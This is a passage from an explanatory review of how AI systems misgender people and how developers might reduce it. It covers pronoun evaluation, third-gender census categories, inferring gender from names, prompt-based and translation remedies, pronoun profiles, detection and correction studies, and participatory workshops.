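Misgendering is also hard to score when people use more than one set of pronouns. If someone uses both "she" and "they", a test that allows only one correct answer will mark the other pronoun as an error. Accepting either pronoun everywhere doesn't work for someone whose pronouns depend on the setting, because the correct pronoun then depends on who will read the text.

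A person's pronouns and gender can also change over time. Cao and Daumé found that 94.5% of the papers they could classify on this point treated gender as fixed. Some of those papers collected years of a person's social media posts and assumed the person's current gender applied to all of them. Adding a third gender label to such a dataset would not correct that assumption.

### Identities outside the Western categories

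"Non-binary" is a category from a particular culture. The Muxes of Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, have a recognized place in Zapotec society, distinct from those of men and women. The Jogappas of Karnataka, in India, and the Mahuwahines of Hawaii have their own traditions. Dev and colleagues argue that a framework based on English and Western ideas of gender can't describe these identities accurately, and they acknowledge that their own account of non-binary gender doesn't adequately include them. Cao and Daumé deliberately included some documents about hijras, Muxes, Samoan fa'afafine and others, but say their collection remains mostly Western.

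India's 2011 census added a third category, "Others", and counted transgender people for the first time, according to Brindaalakshmi K's *Transgender erasure in AI*. It was unclear who belonged in this category. It could cover hijras, kinnars and Jogappas, all of whom have long histories in South Asia, and it offered no separate place for trans men and trans women. As a result, the census undercounted transgender people, and the authorities used its figures to distribute funds. Some states, including Meghalaya, cited the small number of transgender people as a reason for having no policy on them.

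A third category can also be forced on people who don't want it. In 2014 India's Supreme Court recognized a right to identify as male, female or transgender. But a law passed in 2019 required trans people to register as transgender first, and to provide a medical certificate if they then wanted to register as a man or a woman. The third category was therefore an obstacle for a trans woman who wanted documents that listed her as a woman.

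People whose national digital identity, Aadhaar, listed them as transgender had to link it to their tax number, but the tax system rejected the link because it had no transgender category. The government added one only after the Supreme Court ordered it to. Brindaalakshmi K notes that disconnected offline records had been easier for trans people to use, because no system compared one entry with another.

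None of this means that India should have kept two categories. Before 2011 the census didn't recognize transgender people, and the 2014 ruling gave them a legal basis for demanding better treatment. But "Others" is an uninformative label, so a count of people under it is little help in working out how many hijras there are or what they need.

### Guessing gender from names

Researchers who don't know people's gender often infer it from their names. Devinney and colleagues found that 29 of the 176 papers they examined used first names as evidence of gender, and all of these methods assumed two genders. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) review the use of names to infer gender, race and other characteristics. They separate problems of validity (whether the method measures what it is supposed to) from ethical problems such as cultural insensitivity and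 harm to people it misclassifies.

The name Jean illustrates the validity problem, since it usually belongs to a man in French and a woman in English. Associations between names and genders also change from one generation to the next, and in some cultures names don't indicate gender at all. A researcher can discard ambiguous names, but Devinney and colleagues warn that this skews the sample toward the cultural majority.

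A tool with only two possible answers, like Genderify, is wrong about every non-binary person. Collecting more names won't help, because these errors are systematic and don't cancel out. The tool can still look accurate. If 1% of the people in a dataset are non-binary and the tool is right about everyone else, it is 99% accurate.

Researchers sometimes test such tools on data that also assumes only two genders. Keyes describes a paper that tested face-based gender recognition on Twitter users whose profiles contained words like "dad" or "girl". The software's labels matched 82% of the profiles with female words and 86% of those with male words. The test left out anyone whose profile used neither kind of word.

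*What's in a Name?* offers a better comparison because it checks the tools' guesses against what scientific authors said about themselves, in nearly 20,000 responses. Publication records don't usually include demographic information, and most research on the subject has relied on automated guesses from names. This study asked authors directly because it also covered characteristics such as sexuality, disability and class background, which no name reveals.

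Using names to indicate gender is more defensible in tests that involve no real people, because the names can't be wrong about anyone. If a researcher gives a chatbot two job applications that are identical except for the name, "Emily" or "Greg", the names only need to suggest a gender to the chatbot. The comparison can still mislead, because names also suggest age, ethnicity and class. Researchers therefore need many names for each gender. Such a test also can't easily include non-binary applicants, because few names suggest that someone is non-binary.

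### Measuring without a third box

Many tests don't require information about anyone's gender identity, because they can check whether a system's output agrees with how the original text refers to a person. Kotek and colleagues took this approach in *ProText*, where replacing "they" with "she" is an error whatever the person's gender. By contrast, Tang and colleagues asked models to infer gender identity from pronouns, arguing that moderation tools, summarizers and virtual assistants have to do so. A summarizer seldom has to, since it can write correctly about Sam, the non-binary conference speaker, by using Sam's pronoun, "they".

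Checking a summary against its source text does not catch misgendering in the source. If a colleague's notes misgender Sam, an accurate summary will repeat the mistake and pass the test. *ProText* also omits some of the people most likely to be misgendered. Kotek and colleagues excluded combinations such as a "mom" called "he" or a typically masculine name with "she", because their writers found them confusing and often produced inconsistent texts. A trans woman who has kept a masculine name therefore has no counterpart among the named people in the dataset. The researchers note that others can add such cases automatically.

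Researchers who study real people can ask them their gender. Devinney and colleagues endorse guidelines by Brian Larson that make self-identification the "gold standard" for assigning people to gender categories. Brindaalakshmi K also supports self-identification, without requiring a medical certificate, and adds that some studies and services don't need to ask about gender at all. A good questionnaire would let people describe their gender in their own words, state their pronouns separately and give more than one answer.

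Self-description takes longer than running names through a program, some people won't answer, and researchers have to protect the answers because they are sensitive. If researchers later combine free-text answers to get a large enough group, they bring back the problem of the third category. They can still explain which answers they combined and let others group them differently, which isn't possible when the form offered only "other".

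The simplest way to improve software tests is to report the results for each set of pronouns separately, as Cao and Daumé did with their detection rates. In the invented example, a separate line for "they" would have shown the 40% error rate. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) evaluates models with non-binary pronouns across several kinds of task. An index makes it easy to rank models, but a model can have a high average and still never get "xe" right, so developers need the separate figures too.

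Results reported separately for each pronoun still don't fully show how a system treats non-binary people. A non-binary person who uses "she" is counted only under "she", even if the system gets the pronoun right but then calls them a "lady". Researchers could ask people whether this bothers them, but most software tests use invented people.

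## Ways to reduce misgendering, and who bears their costs

A developer whose summarizer gets "they" wrong 40% of the time can give the model better instructions, let users choose between versions or enter their pronouns, or run another program to check the finished text. These remedies differ in how many errors they prevent and who does the remaining work, and some cause the system to misgender people it previously described correctly.

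### When neutral wording is wrong

Most remedies rely on neutral wording at some point because it avoids false guesses. If a transcript gives no clue to a doctor's gender, a summary that uses "the doctor" or "they" can't refer to a woman as a man. But a system that writes neutrally about everyone ignores what people have said about themselves. A trans woman whose colleagues called her "she" throughout a meeting may take "they" in the summary as a refusal to call her a woman. Kotek and colleagues, whose test counts every neutral pronoun as correct, recommend changing that rule for texts where someone has stated a preference.

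Neutral wording can also hide non-binary people. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contrasts neutral wording, which treats all genders alike, with "direct non-binary language", which includes neopronouns and new word endings and makes non-binary people more visible. A neutral Italian biography of Sam, the non-binary conference speaker, would contain no errors, but it would look just like the biography of a man or woman who had left their gender out.

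A sensible compromise is to use gendered words when the text states a person's gender and neutral words when it doesn't. This protects the trans woman in the meeting and prevents most false guesses, but it doesn't make Sam more visible in Italian. Someone also has to decide what counts as stating a gender. Savoldi and colleagues, for example, accept "he", "she" and "Mr" as evidence, but not names.

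### Instructions in the prompt

Developers can apply such a rule most easily in the prompt, since they don't have to retrain the model. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, wrote instructions for 42 languages and dialects in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*. They started from a style guide for inclusive writing in each language, asked ten native speakers per language to rate their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and revised the instructions in response.

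Average agreement was 4.2. German scored only 3.7 for Germany and 3.8 for Switzerland, mainly because the guide recommended the gender star. Some speakers supported the star, while others objected that the main regulatory body for German spelling had not accepted it. The revised instructions tell the model to prefer neutral nouns and to use the star sparingly, only if the user has already used it. This follows the user's habits more than the wishes of the person described. A non-binary employee who likes the star won't see it in a summary requested by a colleague who never uses it.

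The disagreement extended beyond German to Hebrew and Croatian. Hebrew scored 3.4, and its speakers objected that the dots and dashes used for inclusive forms interrupt reading. One Croatian speaker compared the project to fitting "a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson".

The researchers then tested the instructions on meeting summaries in 27 of the languages. GPT-4o wrote transcripts of 20 invented meetings in each language, and native speakers corrected them. Some participants were men, women, non-binary or genderfluid, and others had no stated gender. GPT-4o summarized every transcript with and without the instructions, and three native speakers per language judged the summaries. They counted a gender assumption when a summary gave someone a gender without evidence, and a gender mistake when a summary contradicted evidence of someone's gender.

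| Measure | Without instructions | With instructions | Share of languages that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% | 54% |
| Average quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 65% |

The first row probably exaggerates the benefit. Both versions of the prompt told GPT-4o to begin by naming all the participants and specifying their gender, which encourages it to guess when someone's gender is unknown. Few people would ask for this in an ordinary summary, so the 70% is probably too high for normal use. The instructions may also have worked partly by counteracting this request.

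Mistakes are the more serious error, and their results varied by language. They increased slightly in Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian, and sharply in Russian. With 20 meetings per language, each summary accounts for five percentage points, so the slight increases may mean little, but the Russian one is harder to dismiss. Russian speakers had rated the guide 4.5 out of 5, which suggests that people can approve of an instruction that a model then follows badly.

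A company could easily miss such a problem. When Sitaram and colleagues had GPT-4o instead of people judge the summaries, it reported fewer mistakes in Russian. Its agreement with the human judges about mistakes was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The developer bears most of the cost of this remedy, because each language needs its own consultants and testers. Users benefit without doing anything, but the people misgendered in the remaining 14% of summaries still have to notice and correct the errors. It is unclear whether the instructions also caused new misgendering. Sitaram and colleagues count neutral language as misgendering when the system knows the person's gendered pronouns, but they don't report separately how often this happened.

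Only 2% of the native speakers consulted identified as non-binary. With ten speakers for each of 42 languages, that is about eight people, so the instructions for most languages had no non-binary reviewer.

### Gender-neutral translation

Gender-neutral wording is harder to produce when translating into German or Italian than when summarizing in English, because it may require a new phrase for every person in the text. Translation systems seldom produce it unprompted. Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher (2024), in *Building Bridges*, had eight systems translate 115 English nouns for people, such as "counsellor" and "donor", into German. For single nouns without context, 93% to 96% of the translations were masculine.

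They then tested GPT-3.5 and DeepL on 433 passages about groups of mixed or unknown gender, taken from Wikipedia and the European Parliament. About 85% of the German translations were masculine. Nearly all the rest were neutral, but mostly because German already has a common neutral plural for the word, as it does for "travellers".

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* shows what happens when the prompt asks for neutral wording. Its dataset, mGeNTE, extends the English–Italian dataset GeNTE to Spanish, German and Greek. For each language, it has 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament, half of which state a person's gender. The other half don't, such as a sentence about "pensioners". The usual Italian translation of that word is the masculine *i pensionati*, but a professional translator wrote *le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people") instead.

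The researchers asked five open models to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The models labeled the sentences well, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94, and they usually kept the right gender when the English stated it. But they often used gendered words to translate sentences they had labeled neutral. For many combinations of model and language, less than half of the sentences labeled neutral received a neutral translation. Italian and Greek had the lowest rates of correct neutral translation.

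To find out why, Savoldi and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output of Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the five models. The label "neutral" contributed about equally to neutral translations and to those that wrongly contained gender. The model had evidently classified the sentence correctly without using that classification in its translation. Worked examples and detailed guidelines contributed more, and prompts that included guidelines gave better results. Developers can therefore improve these translations somewhat without new training. All five models have successors, which may do better.

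Whoever checks the translation does the remaining work, often with no standard phrase to look up. When three professional translators independently rewrote the same 200 sentences in neutral language, their solutions were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language.

Neutral translation also changes who has to edit the biography from Leeds. With the masculine default, the man makes no edits, the woman makes three, and Sam makes six to reach *Vengo da Leeds e lavoro nella ricerca* ("I come from Leeds and work in research"). If the system gives all three the neutral sentence instead, Sam has nothing to edit. But if the woman and the man want "born" and "became" back, each must make six edits to restore the gendered version. The gap between women and men disappears, but the total rises from nine edits to twelve. If both are happy with the neutral sentence, the total falls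 to zero. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how many people want their gender stated, which no one seems to have measured for translations.

Translating one sentence at a time, as these tests do, creates another risk. A biography may introduce someone as "she" and then go several sentences without a pronoun. A system that translates each sentence separately could use feminine forms for her at first and neutral forms after that, even though the text made her gender clear.

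### Showing both versions or suggesting neither

A translation system can also leave the choice to the user. Google Translate used to translate the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor", and the Turkish for "he or she is a nurse" as "she is a nurse". In 2018 it began to show feminine and masculine versions together. At first this worked for phrases and sentences from Turkish into English, and for single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, according to Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*.

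According to Google's help page as of June 2026, the feature offers feminine and masculine versions of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. The two versions appear in alphabetical order by label, so English-speaking users see "feminine" first. Users can't save only one of them. The page describes no version for non-binary people, although Google wrote in its 2018 announcement that it was "already thinking about" how to address non-binary gender.

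The labels would help the woman from Leeds, since she could pick the feminine version without knowing which Italian endings to change. *Test Suites Task* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) shows why such help is needed. It tested 11 systems on translation from English into German. For first-person sentences without a gender clue, the systems produced the right form 84% to 100% of the time when the speaker was a man, but 11% to 50% of the time when the speaker was a woman. Google's paired versions cover short sentences rather than a full biography, and nobody appears to have measured how much correction they save.

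The method also becomes impractical when a text mentions several people. Five people of unknown gender give 32 combinations of masculine and feminine, or 243 if each person also has a neutral option. A system could let the user choose separately for each person, but the user would have to make five decisions and might not know the right answer for everyone.

Google took the opposite approach with Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence. In January 2018 a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the program suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Google tried several fixes that failed, then blocked gendered pronouns from the suggestions (Public Radio East's *Google tweaks email program that assumed an investor was male*, 2018). After "I love", Gmail might suggest "you" or "it", but not "him" or "her" (Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns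 like 'her' or 'him' from its new AI*). Google told Mashable that the block was already in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018 (*Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist*). No public source appears to confirm whether the block is still in place.

The block makes everyone who writes about other people type a few more letters. It prevents wrong pronouns in the suggestions without requiring anyone to disclose anything. But it works only because a person finishes the sentence. A program that writes an entire summary has to refer to people somehow, and an Italian translation can't leave out the gendered ending of *nato* ("born").

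Hiding gender from a model is also different from blocking a word in its output. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026), which deals with models that process speech, warns that a model that can't detect a speaker's gender may choose pronouns arbitrarily, and therefore includes a separate test for misgendering. Such a model may rely less on stereotypes about voices and still misgender people.

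### Letting people state their pronouns once

An obvious way to reduce errors that recur every day is to store a user's pronouns in a profile. A product that applied them automatically could spare someone who uses "xe" from repeating them, though some errors would probably remain when a text mentions other people. How much correction work such profiles save in practice is unknown.

In *MisgenderMender*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) asked 33 gender-diverse people in the United States what they wanted from automated remedies for misgendering. Many of the answers concerned profiles where users enter their pronouns. Respondents wanted to enter neopronouns, change their entry at any time and decide where a system could use it. Some wanted different pronouns in different settings, such as a neopronoun in LGBTQ+ spaces and "they" elsewhere. Someone might also want software to correct academic citations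 but not job applications.

A single profile can't meet these wishes. Suppose an employee uses "they" with close colleagues, who know that the employee is non-binary, and "she" with clients, who don't. If the meeting software puts "they" into a summary that goes to a client, it outs the employee even though the pronoun is correct. The survey's respondents feared such accidental disclosure, and they feared that somebody could use a database of pronouns to find and target trans people. Some also doubted that any stored record could adequately represent fluid identities.

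If only trans and non-binary employees fill in the pronoun field in their profile, an entry reveals that they are trans or non-binary. If a company requires everyone to fill it in, an employee who isn't ready to come out has to either do so or enter a pronoun that misgenders them. A voluntary field that many people use seems least harmful, but the software then needs a rule for people who leave it empty.

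Pronouns alone are also too little information for many tasks, such as choosing whether to call Sam *ricercatore*, *ricercatrice* or *ricercatorə* in Italian. The profiles in *MisgenderMender* include a person's name, gender identity, pronouns, preferred kind of gendered words and any deadname, the former name that a trans person no longer uses. Software needs the deadname to recognize it in a text, but it may be what the person least wants a company to store. Hossain and colleagues profiled only public figures whose information was already public, and they forbid using their work in any application without the informed consent of the people concerned.

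Profiles therefore spare people repeated correction but require them to disclose the information, keep it up to date and judge who might see it. This may suit somebody who is already out everywhere, but others may be safer correcting an occasional summary.

### Detecting and correcting misgendering

Software can also check for misgendering in text that a person or a model has already produced. More than three-quarters of the respondents in the *MisgenderMender* survey wanted automatic detection, whatever the type of text. Fewer wanted automatic correction. About two-thirds wanted it in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted it on social media, where slightly more wanted platforms to hide or delete misgendering posts.

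Some respondents objected that changing a person's post would restrict free speech. Others pointed out that it could make a hostile writer look like an ally, which would give trans readers a false sense of safety. Neither objection applies to a sentence a chatbot wrote. Some respondents wanted only a warning, so they could interpret the original words themselves.

Hossain and colleagues followed these preferences in their dataset of 3,790 texts about 30 trans and non-binary public figures. The task for posts on X and comments on YouTube is only to detect misgendering, while the task for AI-generated text is to detect and correct it. They gave GPT-4 a profile of the person and asked whether each text misgendered them. These approximate counts follow from the published scores:

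| Source | Texts with misgendering | Misgendering that GPT-4 found | Other texts that GPT-4 wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 81 | 61 | 53 |
| YouTube | 352 | 319 | 77 |
| AI-generated text | 263 | 212 | 284 |

GPT-4 found most of the misgendering, but more than half of its warnings about AI-generated text were false. Those texts were deliberately difficult, because many of the prompts asked for questions, disagreements or typing errors. In one example, the writer used to think of the musician Lil Uzi Vert as a "he-man" but no longer does. GPT-4 counted this as misgendering, but human annotators did not. False warnings could lead a platform to hide posts that discuss or quote misgendering, including posts by trans people.

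Hossain and colleagues tried an ordinary filter for abusive language, and it detected none of the misgendering in the AI-generated text, because a polite sentence can still contain the wrong pronoun.

GPT-4 appeared much better at correcting misgendering than at detecting it. It removed the misgendering in 97% of cases and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%, compared with 78.7% and 28.1% for a simpler program that replaced words from a list. But the researchers gave both programs only sentences that annotators had already marked as misgendering. In a complete system, GPT-4 would first have to find these sentences itself. If it found 81% of them and corrected 97% of those, it would fix about 78% overall. It would also receive the 284 sentences it had wrongly flagged, and the researchers did not test what it would do to them.

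One of GPT-4's unnecessary changes shows how correction can misgender someone new. The original prompt asked for an article about a woman in the life of the actor Elliot Page, and one sentence in the text described a woman born in 1846 who had been a missionary in China. Without the rest of the article, GPT-4 treated "she" as referring to Page and changed it to "he", which also attributed the woman's birth date and career to Page.

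Some respondents proposed a writing assistant that suggests a correction and lets the writer accept it, which would avoid many such mistakes. This moves the work of correction from the misgendered person to the writer, who can fix the error before anyone else reads it but also has to deal with false warnings. The dataset contains no one who uses neopronouns, so the scores don't show how well this would work for people who do.

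### Involving the people affected

All these remedies depend on decisions about what people want, and developers can involve those people before building anything. *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-day workshop in Austria on translation into German. Its 21 participants were ten translators, six experts in machine translation, and five queer and non-binary people, although some belonged to more than one group. They discussed machine translations, imagined ideal solutions, rewrote profiles of characters such as Peter Pan in gender-fair German, and then worked on strategies that might be practical.

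The participants did not agree on one form of German. Of the 20 who voted, ten preferred language that explicitly includes all genders and ten preferred neutral language. Three smaller groups each chose a different strategy. One supported a gradual approach that would first make women visible, then include non-binary people, and finally use neutral forms to avoid outing anyone. Another chose neutral nouns ending in *-ens*. The third chose the Sylvain system, partly because its fourth grammatical gender keeps information that neutral wording would lose.

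Each choice had a drawback, and one participant summed up the search for a universal solution as "one size fails all". The *-ens* nouns have no separate plural and resemble the German genitive. The Sylvain system could lead to a new kind of misgendering, because a translator who used its forms for every English "they" would assign a specific gender to people whose gender was unknown.

The participants mainly asked for translation software that lets users select a strategy and makes suggestions suited to the text. They also wanted any strategy to be readable, easy to pronounce and unlikely to out someone. The workshop did not produce a system, so there is no evidence yet of how many errors such software would prevent.

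Participation also takes time and effort. People took three days off work to attend, and the organizers had hoped for ten participants from each group but found only five queer and non-binary people. In the discussions, that group said they often felt like applicants who have to ask for inclusion. If every developer organized a similar workshop, the same small community would have to explain its needs repeatedly. Sharing the results, as Gromann and colleagues did with their handout and workshop plan, reduces some of this work.

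The Microsoft study by Sitaram and colleagues covered 42 languages with a short survey and very few non-binary people. The workshop by Gromann and colleagues spent three days on one language with a group that was about a quarter queer and non-binary. The survey could show that Germans disagree about the gender star, but workshop participants could explore why people choose different forms and how each form would affect others.

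Customizable software also needs a default, because many users will never open the settings. If the default is masculine, women and non-binary people have to find the option and change it. If the default is neutral unless the text states a gender, fewer people have to change anything, but a woman whose text doesn't mention her gender may still have to ask for *ricercatrice*.
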